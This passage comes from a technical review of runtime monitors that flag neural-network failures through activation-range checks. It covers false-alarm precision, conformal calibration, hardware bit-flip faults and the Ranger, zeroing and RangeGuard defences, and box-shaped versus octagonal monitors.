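Suppose a network processes a million inputs and fails on 10 of them. A monitor that detects 90% of failures raises 9 correct alarms. If its false-alarm rate is 0.125%, it also raises about 1,250 false alarms on the other 999,990 inputs. Only about 0.7% of its alarms (9 of 1,259) are correct.

In general, if a share $p$ of inputs are failures, the monitor detects a share $r$ of them, and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

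$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

Catching more failures barely raises the precision when $p$ is this small. Catching all 10 would raise it only to 0.8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, roughly 140 times lower than Cheng's best figure.

Whether a precision of 0.7% is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Running the network again on 1,259 inputs out of a million adds almost no computation. A car that braked at every alarm would brake for no reason 1,250 times in a little over nine hours of driving. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier fault detector that looked for spikes in the activations and had a false-alarm rate of over 30%. It relied on rerunning the program to recover the correct output, and their reimplementation of it added 74% to the computation.

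### What fewer false alarms cost in misses

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, widen each range by subtracting a small constant from the minimum and adding it to the maximum. The same constant can be large for a unit that ranges from 0 to 0.2 and negligible for one that ranges from 0 to 50. This is a reason to widen each range in proportion to its size, as Henzinger and colleagues do.

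Henzinger and colleagues took an enlargement factor of 0.09 from their MNIST test results. It was the largest factor that any of about 5,000 normal test images required. If new images are exchangeable with these, then by the same derivation the next one has a probability of about 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%, of requiring a larger factor. Enlarging the ranges also makes the monitor miss every failure whose activations fall in the added margin.

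That margin can become very wide if the engineer wants a guarantee without a log of this size. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan criticise the common practice of assuming a Gaussian distribution and taking three standard deviations on either side of the mean, which would cover 99.7% of values if the assumption held. They recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It bounds the share of values that are $k$ or more standard deviations from the mean at $1/k^2$, so three standard deviations are guaranteed to cover only 89% of values. Guaranteeing 99.7% takes about 18 standard deviations. Few novel inputs are likely to fall outside a range that is six times as wide.

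Quantile limits set slightly inside the logged extremes, like those of Hinkamp and colleagues, catch smaller deviations, but the false-alarm rate no longer falls as the log grows. If each unit's upper limit is the 99.9th percentile of its logged values, about 0.1% of normal inputs will exceed that limit however long the log is. With 40 units, up to about 4% of normal inputs can cause a false alarm.

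Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off in a network that steers a car. They clamped out-of-range values instead of raising alarms, so tighter limits made the network less accurate. Lowering the limits from the maximum to the 99.9th percentile cut the share of injected faults that turned the steering by more than 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%, but raised the average steering error without any fault from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees. At the 98th percentile, that error was 4.88 degrees.

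A monitor can reduce false alarms by flagging an input only when several units leave their ranges. Suppose 40 units have limits tight enough that each is out of range on 1% of normal inputs. If the violations are independent, 33% of normal inputs have at least one, but only 0.75% have three or more. Real violations tend to occur on the same inputs, so the improvement is smaller. If all 40 units left their ranges on the same 1% of inputs, the false-alarm rate would be 1% whether the monitor required one violation or forty. Requiring three violations also misses any failure that pushes only one or two units out of range, such as a corrupted number whose effect has not yet spread.

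**Conformal calibration.** Instead of guessing how many violations to tolerate, an engineer can read the number off a second set of normal inputs. The method is called conformal calibration. The engineer first fixes the ranges and a score, such as the number of violations, and then computes the score for $m$ normal inputs that were not used to set the ranges. A new input with score $s$ gets the p-value

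$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge s}{m+1},$$

and the monitor raises an alarm if $p$ is at most a chosen level $\alpha$. If only 4 of 999 calibration inputs score as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.005. For exchangeable inputs, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, for the same reason as before: a normal input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

Conformal calibration's guarantee doesn't depend on the number of units, because each input has only one score. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) uses this in particle physics, taking the highest score over many regions before calibrating so that the calibration accounts for the number of regions and the correlations between them. To guarantee one false alarm an hour at thirty images a second, conformal calibration needs about 108,000 independent normal images. A plain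 box over 40 ReLU units needs 4.3 million to get the same guarantee from the bound $d/(n+1)$, where $d$ is the number of units and $n$ is the number of normal images.

Calibration limits only false alarms, and how many anomalies the monitor misses depends on the score. Hashemi and colleagues calibrated their object-detection monitor on 100 street images. They left the two +1 terms out of the formula, so their 5% threshold guaranteed a false-alarm rate of at most 6/101, or 5.9%. On 100 new images, the monitor raised 3 false alarms when it watched the last hidden layer and 6 when it watched the layer before it. They then altered the images with random noise or with an attack that changes pixels to mislead the network. The table gives the number of images out of 100 that caused no alarm.

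| Alteration | Last hidden layer | Layer before |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, variance 0.02 | 93 | 91 |
| Noise, variance 0.04 | 9 | 8 |
| Noise, variance 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, strength 0.02 | 35 | 39 |
| Attack, strength 0.04 | 8 | 11 |
| Attack, strength 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor missed the weakest noise more than nine times in ten. Hashemi and colleagues consider this less critical because the network still found large objects. But they also report that this noise greatly reduced the number of objects detected, which matters because small objects can include distant pedestrians.

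### When a calibrated rate does not hold

According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), the guarantee holds only if calibration and new inputs are exchangeable and the scoring rule stays fixed while the program scores both. Even then, the rate is an average over possible calibration sets and all normal inputs.

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of inputs. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), on classifying astronomical objects, sorted normal inputs into fifths by anomaly score. With a 5% threshold, all the false alarms fell in the highest fifth, where the rate was close to 25%. This is inevitable because high scores trigger the alarms. For a car, it could mean almost no false alarms on an ordinary day and very many on a foggy night. Calibrating each predicted class separately, as this classifier does, guarantees the rate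 within each class, but not in fog unless fog is calibrated as a separate group.

The guarantee can fail when the data changes. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for models that control robots. One ranked failures well, but its actual false alarm rate was 26.5%, compared with a target of 5% on validation data. The street-scene monitor of Hashemi and colleagues raised an alarm on every image from two other driving datasets.

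With a fixed false-alarm rate per input, a system that runs all day will almost certainly raise a false alarm after enough inputs. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the chance of any false alarm over an entire run to a chosen level $\alpha$. Its monitors check models that predict how an agent moves through its surroundings, and they work like a gambler betting against the model. In one example, the model gives an intended move a probability of success between 0.65 and 0.85. A successful move multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and a failed move multiplies it by 0.4. If the model is right, the expected multiplier is at most $0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. If the true probability is 0.95, the expected multiplier is 1.065 and the money tends to grow. The monitor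 raises an alarm when the money reaches $1/\alpha$ times the starting amount, or 20 times for $\alpha = 5\%$.

An engineer could place similar bets on range violations, but the evidence would take time to build up. A failure that lasts for one image would probably pass without an alarm. Even a lasting failure goes undetected for a while. At ten images a second, the rate Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan use as their example, a delay of ten images is one second of driving.

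### Whether a box ever stops growing

Henzinger and colleagues call a box converged when no further input of a known class would enlarge it. They prove that an input outside a converged box does not belong to the class the network predicted, so every alarm is genuine. The proof is correct but follows directly from the definition, because a converged box already contains every input correctly assigned to its class.

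No finite log can show that a box has converged. A converged box exists in principle, because pixel values are bounded and so a trained network's activations are too. But a unit's maximum stays unchanged through the second half of a log half of the time, even when new values can still exceed it. Under the assumptions of the derivation, doubling a log produces an average of 0.69 new maxima per unit, however long the log already is. For the 40 MNIST units, another 6,000 images of one digit would raise the upper limits up to about 28 times in total.

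Henzinger and colleagues only simulated convergence, by adding the test images of the known classes to the log. Chen and colleagues report that the ranges in VGG16 quickly converge as the log grows, but they measured each range as a percentage of its final value over the same log, so the curve always ends at 100%, even if later images would exceed the range. Five later images did exceed the limits.

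The proof also assumes that the network computes as designed. If a flipped bit makes one activation enormous but leaves the predicted class correct, a converged box still raises an alarm, which counts as a false alarm under the definition used here.

An engineer can measure the false-alarm rate instead of trying to establish convergence. If none of 10,000 independent normal inputs outside the log causes an alarm, the rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. At thirty images a second, a rate just under 0.03% would still mean a false alarm about every two minutes.

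## Corrupted hardware values, the failures ranges catch best

Because of how computers store numbers, a hardware fault that changes a stored number enough to mislead the network has usually multiplied it by an enormous factor. Even wide limits can catch a change that large.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit stores the sign $s$, eight bits store an exponent $e$ from 0 to 255, and 23 bits store a fraction $f$ between 0 and 1. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

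$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times (1+f).$$

For 0.5, the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and the fraction is zero. If a fault flips the first of those eight bits, the exponent becomes 254 and the number becomes $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, give this example for a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits. Other flips in 0.5 do much less:

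| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | $2.7 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

The exponent bits are worth 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Flipping a bit worth $w$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by $2^w$, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by $2^w$. Flipping one fraction bit changes a number by at most half its size, and Ko and colleagues show that flipping all of them changes it by less than its own size.

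Most weights are close to zero. In a 32-bit float, every number between −2 and 2 has a stored exponent of 127 or less, so its highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping any other bit keeps the number between −2 and 2, so only a flip of the highest exponent bit can turn a small weight into a huge one.

### Why large errors grow and small ones fade

Chen and colleagues explain the spread of errors by noting that most operations in a network are monotone, which means that as the input increases, the output either never decreases or never increases. A larger error in a given place therefore generally has a larger effect on later layers. A value of $10^{38}$ multiplied by a weight of 0.01 still adds $10^{36}$ to a sum whose other terms may be around 1. The value also feeds many units in the next layer. Units that give it a positive weight output enormous values, and ReLU units that give it a negative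 weight output zero. From there on, the activations depend on the corrupted value and hardly at all on the image.

An error that raises an activation from 0.5 to 0.75 adds only 0.0025 to the next sum if the weight is 0.01. If the sum stays negative, a ReLU removes the error. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations, discard it unless the affected activation is the largest. Any remaining error changes a classifier's answer only if the top two classes had nearly equal scores.

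The faults that change answers are thus mostly the ones that produce very large activations, which is what a range check detects.

### Flipping bits in three image classifiers

Geissler and colleagues measured how well this works on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet, three standard image classifiers. They used 143,000 ImageNet training images to set one range for each monitored layer, rather than for each unit. All the lower limits were zero. The upper limits varied by layer and reached about 45 in ResNet-50, 170 in AlexNet and 360 in VGG-16.

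They then flipped one random bit per image, in either a weight or an activation, and repeated a run of 10,000 such faults ten times. They counted a fault as harmful if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. They separately counted faults that produced infinity or "not a number" (the result of an undefined calculation), since software can recognise those without ranges.

| Network and location of the fault | Harmful faults | Share of harmful faults in the highest exponent bit | Precision | Recall |
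|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, weights | 1.8% | 99.8% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| ResNet-50, activations | 1.3% | 96.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| VGG-16, weights | 2.4% | 99.7% | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| VGG-16, activations | 1.6% | 39.7% | 0.820 | 1.000 |
| AlexNet, weights | 2.2% | 99.5% | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| AlexNet, activations | 1.3% | 24.5% | 0.913 | 0.994 |

Recall was at least 0.989 everywhere. For weights, this is because at least 99.5% of the harmful faults were flips of the highest exponent bit (third column). Such a flip turns a weight of 0.01 into $3.4 \times 10^{36}$, and almost no activation is small enough to bring the product of the two back below 360. Only about 3% of the random flips hit this bit, but according to the table's figures, well over half of those changed the answer, while flips of fraction bits never did.

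Activations are often larger than weights. In an activation of 2 or more, the highest exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it makes the number tiny. Flipping a lower exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes the number larger. Flipping the second-highest bit turns 2 into $3.7 \times 10^{19}$, while flipping the bit worth 4 turns 20 into just 320. Geissler and colleagues attribute the lower precision for activations to flips of these lower bits, which often pushed a value out of range without changing the answer and so caused alarms that counted as false.

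The precision figures would not hold in normal use, where faults are rare, because every image in the test was run with a fault. Geissler and colleagues checked that no test image went outside the ranges when run without a fault, but 1,000 images are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate is below about 0.3%.

### Ranger, which clamps values instead of raising an alarm

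An alarm is of limited use in a car that has no time to run the network again, so Chen and colleagues wrote Ranger, a program that adds clamping to an existing network. Clamping is meant to reduce large errors to a size the network can tolerate.

Ranger takes its limits from a random 20% of the training data, and logging them took about an hour for VGG16, the largest network tested. It clamps the output of every activation layer (a layer that applies a function such as the ReLU) at the highest value logged for that layer. It applies the same limits to any pooling or reshaping layer that follows, because those layers cannot produce a value larger than their largest input. When a layer joins two lists of activations, Ranger uses the lower of the two lower limits and the higher of the two upper limits.

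Chen and colleagues illustrate why clamping only the activation layers is not enough. Suppose a pooling layer sits between an activation layer with an upper limit of 10 and another with an upper limit of 1,000. A fault changes the pooling layer's output from 2 to 1,026. If Ranger clamped only the activation layers, the error would spread through the calculations before the second activation layer, which would clamp every affected output at 1,000. If the pooling layer also has a limit of 10, the 1,026 becomes 10 before it spreads.

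The tests of Ranger covered six classifiers and two networks that steer a car. Each fault flipped a single bit in the result of one of the network's operations. The tests used several thousand faults and ten inputs per network, all of which the network handled correctly without faults. For the steering networks, the tests measured how often a fault changed the angle by more than 15, 30, 60 or 120 degrees, and the steering figures below are averages over these four thresholds.

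| Networks | Harmful faults without Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, average | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% |

Ranger did not make any of the eight networks less accurate when there was no fault, and it added only about 0.5% to the computation. When two to five bits flipped at once, it reduced the rate of harmful faults from 47.55% to 0.87% on two classifiers, and from 58.38% to 6.97% on the steering networks.

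The Dave network did worse because its last step calculates an angle in radians with the arctangent function. Even a small error left after clamping, such as an input moving from 0 to 1, changes the arctangent from 0 to 45 degrees. Chen and colleagues trained a new version that outputs degrees directly. With Ranger, 2.23% of faults changed the new version's angle by more than 120 degrees, compared with 4.01% for the original. A moderate error can leave a classifier's answer unchanged because only the order of its scores matters, but the same error in a steering network changes how far the wheels turn.

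All these figures leave out faults in the last layer, where the activations are the class scores. Suppose normal scores go up to 30, the correct class has a score of 12, and a fault raises a wrong class from 2 to 1,000. Clamping reduces the 1,000 to 30, but the wrong class still has the highest score. Chen and colleagues confirmed in experiments that limits don't help in this layer. The last layer accounts for only 0.0047% of the values a fault could hit in VGG16, so they suggest protecting it by calculating it twice.

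The main tests used a 32-bit fixed-point format, in which each bit stands for a fixed amount. A flip adds or subtracts that amount instead of multiplying the value, but flipping a high bit still causes a large error. Ranger also worked with a 16-bit version, where harmful faults fell from 15.11% to 0.93%. Chen and colleagues expected it to work for 8-bit numbers too but did not test this. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that Ranger did not help in 8-bit integer networks, because its limits mostly matched the format's own minimum and maximum.

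### Clamping compared with setting values to zero

Another option is to replace an out-of-range value with zero. In *FT-ClipAct*, Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) replace each ReLU with a function that outputs zero for anything negative or above a threshold $T$. They start with $T$ at the highest activation in the log. They then inject faults at various rates, measure the network's accuracy, and search for the threshold that keeps accuracy highest overall. The best threshold was always below the logged maximum. Unlike a plain range check, this tuning needs simulated faults as well as normal data.

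Tests of the method flipped random bits in the memory holding the weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Without faults, AlexNet classified 72.8% of the images correctly. When one bit in two million flipped, its average accuracy fell to 51.16% without protection and 69.36% with it. Even at a tenth of that fault rate, accuracy fell to 13.66% in the worst of 50 unprotected runs, but stayed close to 72.8% in the worst protected run.

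Geissler and colleagues compared zeroing with clamping. They flipped only sign and exponent bits, which made harmful faults about four times as common as in their detection test. Ten simultaneous faults in the weights changed at least half of the correct answers in each of the three unprotected networks. Zeroing reduced that share to about 1% or less in every network. Clamping protected the networks much less, especially VGG-16 and AlexNet. Zeroing was also among the best methods against faults in activations, where clamping did well too, except in AlexNet.

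Zeroing probably works better than clamping because it leaves a smaller error after a bit flip. If flipping the highest exponent bit made a floating-point activation huge, the original value was below 2. In a layer with an upper limit of 360, clamping leaves an error of more than 358, while zeroing leaves one of less than 2. A corrupted weight makes this worse because it affects a whole channel, which clamping can fill with the highest recorded value.

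Geissler and colleagues also tried to estimate the original value from the size of the corrupted one, a method called Backflip. A value more than $2^{64}$ times the upper limit can only come from a flip of the highest exponent bit, so Backflip sets it to zero. It replaces anything else above twice the limit with 2. A value between the limit and twice the limit was probably large already, so Backflip clamps it to the limit. Backflip worked about as well as zeroing every out-of-range value.

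Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about zeroing. When they tried it on VGG16, the network gave wrong outputs for three of five inputs. When they instead replaced out-of-range values with random values within the range, accuracy did not change over 1,000 faults. The zeroing test used very few inputs, and the number format may also explain the disagreement. In a fixed-point format, an out-of-range value can easily have been large before the fault, in which case zeroing it removes real information.

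The evidence favours zeroing for floating-point networks. However, if a normal activation is slightly above its limit, zeroing deletes one of the strongest signals in the layer, whereas clamping barely changes it. No healthy image in the test by Geissler and colleagues produced activations outside the ranges, so the test could not measure how much harm this does.

They also examined the mistakes that faults caused in a ResNet-50 that sorts traffic-camera images into eleven classes, such as pedestrian, bike, car and background. Faults in activations most often made the network answer "background", which means it overlooked a road user. Zeroing and Backflip prevented more than 91% of the most common dangerous mistakes of this kind.

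### Quantile markers for many small shifts

A range on the highest activation in a layer cannot detect a disturbance that changes many activations slightly. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes peak shifts, in which a few activations change enormously, from bulk shifts, in which many change a little. Memory faults typically cause peak shifts, while image noise, blur and low contrast cause bulk shifts.

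The monitor adds up the activations in each channel of a layer and sorts the sums. It takes eleven markers from them: the lowest sum, the 10th percentile, the 20th and so on up to the highest. The log provides a range for each marker.

For example, suppose a layer has five channels. On normal images, each channel's sum has been between 0 and 100, but the median of an image's five sums has always been between 25 and 35. A typical image gives the sums 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90. If noise raises the first four by 15, the sums become 25, 35, 45, 55 and 90. Every channel is still within its range and the highest sum is unchanged, but the median is now 45, which is outside its range.

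The last step is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no comparisons. Its inputs are numbers for how far each marker is inside or outside its range, so it can also react to a marker that is still in range. But it learns its comparisons from examples of faults, and it was tested on the same kinds of fault it was trained on.

Geissler and colleagues tested five networks, three of which were object detectors trained on two datasets each. Using all the markers, the monitor recognised 98.0–99.4% of the faults that changed an output, with a precision of 96.1–97.6%. Most of the markers were redundant. For Yolo, one of the object detectors, two markers from two of its 75 convolutional layers did almost as well as all 825. One of the monitored layers usually had to be near the end of the network, or the monitor missed faults in the last layers. Monitoring another layer in the first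 half helped distinguish disturbed images from memory faults. With so few markers, the monitor added 0.3–1.6% to the running time of the object detectors, but 53.8% to that of the much smaller AlexNet.

The markers don't record which channel produced which sum. If two channels swap sums, all eleven markers stay the same, even though the next layer may compute something quite different.

### RangeGuard's ranges inside the memory

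RangeGuard, which Ko and colleagues designed for graphics processor memory, compares a value with what it was when the processor stored it. This memory typically reserves 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data. Conventional error-correcting codes use the check bits to restore flipped bits exactly, but one broken component can corrupt 32 bits at once, too many for 16 check bits to restore. RangeGuard instead uses the check bits to restore each value's approximate size.

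In the version for eight 32-bit values, it works as follows:

1. When the processor writes the values, RangeGuard finds which of 16 preset bands each value belongs to.
2. It calculates the 16 check bits from the eight band numbers, stores them with the data and discards the band numbers.
3. When the processor reads the data, RangeGuard finds the bands again. The check bits reveal whether any have changed and can restore up to two of them.
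4. It replaces each value whose band changed with a preset value from the original band.

A simpler example by Ko and colleagues has four bands: below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and 8 or more. If the highest exponent bit of a stored 0.7 flips, the value becomes about $2.4 \times 10^{38}$, which is in the top band. The check bits show that the original value was in the lowest band, so RangeGuard returns 0.5, the preset value for that band. If a fault turns 0.7 into 1.4 instead, the band does not change and RangeGuard does not detect the error. This is deliberate, since networks usually tolerate errors of that size.

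RangeGuard compares a value with the band that same value was in earlier, so it can catch a change from 3 to 12 even in a unit that often outputs 12. In such a unit, the 12 would fall inside a range built from a log. But RangeGuard protects only stored values. If the processor calculates 12 instead of 3 and then stores it, the check bits will match the wrong number.

Ko and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 and two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, with a mix of single-bit faults and faults up to 32 bits wide. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and on multiple-choice questions, with 100 runs at each fault rate.

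| Network | Rate of flipped bits at which accuracy drops sharply, unprotected | Highest rate with near-normal accuracy, RangeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

In a separate test of the codes alone, a conventional scheme detected 99.996% of the faults up to 32 bits wide but corrected only 0.003%. RangeGuard brought the value back to its original band every time. Its main advantage for these faults is therefore that the network can keep running, whereas a conventional system would have to stop and recover. The slowdown appears to be small. In a simulated graphics processor, the extra checking reduced instructions per clock cycle by 0.008%, though Ko and colleagues have not built the chip.

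### Faults that the tests did not inject

The recall of 0.989 or more that Geissler and colleagues measured in 2021 applies to single random bit flips. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied permanent defects in a detailed simulation of a data-centre graphics processor. They fixed one signal in the circuit at 0 or 1, ran 63 small arithmetic programs and examined about 600 million corrupted results. Just over half of these had become zero. Among the results with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had only one flipped bit, and the exponent bits flipped least often.

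Zero is within every range that starts at zero, including all those in the 2021 test, so a monitor can catch a fault that produces zeros only if it pushes some later value over a limit. Tung and colleagues found that a defect in the circuits that schedule the work often corrupted 20–75% of the output of one of the processor's cores. They did not run neural networks, however, so their figures don't show how many of these faults would change an answer or how many a range check would miss.

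Real hardware defects also cause many small errors. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's hardware tests. Some individual values were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the error in a weight update as a whole never exceeded about 5% of the update's size. Recall can also be much lower when few values are corrupted. In *TrainSDC* (2026), a threshold alarm for language-model training caught 41–43% of the injected faults that changed ten values.

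The 2021 recall figures exclude wrong answers given without a hardware fault, but the false-alarm test suggests how the same limits handle them. With no fault, none of the 1,000 ImageNet test images produced activations outside the ranges. Geissler and colleagues describe choosing these images by class, not by whether the networks classified them correctly. In the 2023 tests, AlexNet misclassified 40% of its ImageNet images without any fault. If its error rate was similar on these 1,000, it misclassified about 400, and the monitor raised no alarm on any of them.

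## Combinations of values that were never logged

A range check compares each unit only with that unit's logged values, so it ignores how units vary together. Suppose a log holds nine activation vectors from two units: (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (9, 9). Both units get the range 1 to 9, so the box of accepted values is a square. If the network later produces (1, 9), the monitor raises no alarm, even though the two units were equal in every logged vector and now differ by 8. Neighbouring logged vectors are only 1.4 apart, but (1, 9) is 5.7 from the nearest one, (5, 5), and no point in the square is farther from the log.

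### How much of a box is empty

A box over $d$ units has $2^d$ corners, which is 4 for two units, 1,024 for ten and about 1.1 trillion for forty. A vector can be close to only one corner, so the 60,000 training images of MNIST can reach at most one in 18 million corners of a 40-unit box. Most corners of a wide layer's box therefore have no logged vector near them, whatever values were logged.

The volume of a ball gives another sense of this. Take a box with equal sides and the largest ball that fits inside it, which touches every side in the middle. For even $d$, the ball fills a share of the box equal to

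$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,(d/2)!}.$$

The largest ball that fits inside a cube fills 79% of the cube's volume in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten and about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ of it in forty. The rest lies towards the corners, which in forty dimensions are 6.3 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is.

These numbers illustrate the geometry and don't estimate how often a monitor misses a failure. Real activations fill neither shape evenly, and the chance of a miss depends on how often failures produce vectors in unsupported regions, the parts of the box with no logged vectors. Normal inputs also produce vectors there. If forty units varied independently, the box would be exactly the right shape, yet almost every new normal vector would be far from all the logged ones. An unsupported region is therefore suspicious only if the units depend on each other, as they do in the square.

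### Finding unsupported corners

In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested what a network does with vectors from such regions. They mark off a strip of width $\delta_j$ at each end of each unit's range. Choosing one of the two strips for every unit gives a small region, which they call a corner. A corner is supported if at least one training input produces a vector in it, and unsupported otherwise. With strips of width 1, the square has two supported corners, around (1, 1) and (9, 9), and two unsupported ones, around (1, 9) and (9, 1).

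No program can check a trillion corners one at a time. Cheng, Wu and colleagues instead turn each vector into a string of bits and store whole sets of strings as binary decision diagrams, the compact format also used for on/off patterns. With three bits per unit, 000 stands for the lower strip and 111 for the upper one, while 001 and 011 stand for the two halves of the interval between them. The search has four steps:

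1. Encode every training vector and store the resulting set of strings.
2. Build the set of all corners. One short rule describes it: each unit's bits are either all 0 or all 1.
3. Remove the training strings from this set, which leaves the unsupported corners.
4. Remove any corner whose string differs from some training string in only a few bits.

The last step is there because nearly all corners are unsupported and a tester can try only a few, so it makes sense to start with those far from any data. In the square, (1, 9) becomes 000111, which differs from the string of every logged vector in three bits. If the log also contained (1, 6), which becomes 000011, the corner would differ from that string in only one bit and have lower priority. When a monitor has several boxes, the program also skips a corner that lies well inside another box.

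The experiments used one network for MNIST and one for the GTSRB traffic signs, with monitors on layers of 40 and 84 units. For each network, Cheng, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 unsupported corners, picked ten random vectors from each and calculated their softmax outputs. On MNIST, the network gave many of these vectors a high softmax value, although their corners differed from all training data in more than three bits. An input that produced such a vector would get a confident answer without triggering an alarm.

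They then retrained the layers after the monitored one. The training vectors kept their labels, and every vector from an unsupported corner was given a target probability of 1/10 for each digit. The earlier layers did not change, so the logged ranges stayed valid. After retraining, the network gave the corner vectors softmax values of about 1/10. Its accuracy barely changed, going from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training images and from 98.8% to 98.84% on the test images.

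This repair is limited because the monitor still accepts these corners, so an operator needs a second check that raises an alarm when the softmax value is low. The 1,000 corners used in the retraining are about one in a billion of those in the MNIST box, and Cheng, Wu and colleagues don't report separate results for corners left out. The method also doesn't search for unsupported regions away from the corners, such as the area around (3, 7) in the square.

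### Whether any image reaches such a corner

An unsupported corner is dangerous only if some input leads to it. Cheng, Wu and colleagues tried two ways of making images that do.

They first looked for the part of an image that drives each unit to its highest or lowest activation, hoping to assemble a new image from these parts. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an activation back to the pixels that contributed to it. For a 20 km/h sign, the areas that produced a unit's highest and lowest activations overlapped considerably, so there were no clearly separate parts to assemble.

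The second way was to start from a training image and adjust its pixels step by step, bringing the activations closer to a chosen corner while pushing the network towards a wrong answer. This worked in some cases. The activations for one altered image of a 1 reached the chosen corner, and the network classified it as a 4. With narrow strips, the method had difficulty reaching a specific corner. A camera would also be unlikely to take an image altered in this way. Cheng, Wu and colleagues say they cannot rule out that suitable images exist for the other corners, and that only formal verification, a mathematical proof covering all inputs, could settle the question.

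Some corners may well be unreachable, because all the units in a layer calculate their activations from the same incoming numbers. If the two units in the example had identical weights and constants, their activations would be equal for every image, and only a hardware fault could produce (1, 9). A range check would miss that fault, but comparing the two activations would reveal it.

### Smaller boxes

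Clustering removes some of the empty space. Three boxes around the vectors 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 cover 12 of the square's 64 units of area, and (1, 9) is outside all of them. The boxes still accept (1, 3). Clustering also raises the chance that a new value from the same cluster falls outside its range, from 2/10 to 2/4.

The benefit of clustering also varies. In the MNIST tests by Wu and colleagues, the clustering setting had no effect on the performance of the output-layer monitors for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9. They suggest checking whether smaller boxes still help by shrinking the boxes further once those for correct and incorrect classifications no longer overlap. If false alarms then rise together with detections, a box may be the wrong shape for the data.

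### Octagons and other shapes

An octagon is a box with extra limits on the sum and the difference of every pair of units. In two dimensions, these limits can cut off the four corners of a rectangle diagonally, which leaves eight sides. In the example, the logged difference between the two units is always 0, so the difference of 8 in (1, 9) causes an alarm.

Each pair of units needs four extra limits, so an octagon over $d$ units has $2d^2$ limits in total, compared with $2d$ for a box. For 40 units, that is 3,200 instead of 80. For the 17,664 values that Hinkamp and colleagues monitored, it would be about 624 million. The time each check takes grows in the same proportion.

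The extra limits also add false alarms. For one MNIST digit and 40 ReLU units, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate rises from 0.67% for a box to 53% for an octagon. The true rate is probably much lower, but lowering the octagon's bound to 0.67% would take 79 times as many images.

Octagons constrain at most two units at a time. Suppose the logged values of three units are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Each pair of units has taken all four combinations of 0 and 1, so an octagon accepts (1, 1, 1), which is not in the log.

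Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons and balls on MNIST. A ball is as quick to check as a box, but they found it too coarse because it has the same radius for every unit. A ball wide enough for a unit that ranges from 0 to 50 also lets a unit that has never exceeded 0.2 reach about 25. A ball doesn't help with the square either, because (1, 9) lies on the edge of the smallest ball around the nine logged vectors.

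The researchers expected octagons to detect more novel inputs than boxes and to raise more false alarms. In the test, boxes on four layers detected more novel inputs and raised fewer false alarms than octagons on the second-to-last layer, and they took 2 seconds compared with 121. The comparison is uneven because the boxes covered three more layers, but it is still informative for an engineer choosing between the two, since monitoring those extra layers takes far less time than limiting every pair of values.

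Extra layers can stand in for diagonal limits, plausibly because a unit in the next layer calculates a weighted sum of this layer's activations. If its weights are −1 and 1, it outputs 0 for every logged vector in the example and 8 for (1, 9), so a range on that unit catches the unfamiliar combination. The range misses (9, 1), because the ReLU turns the sum of −8 into 0. Boxes on several layers therefore include some diagonal limits on earlier layers, in the directions that the network's weights define.

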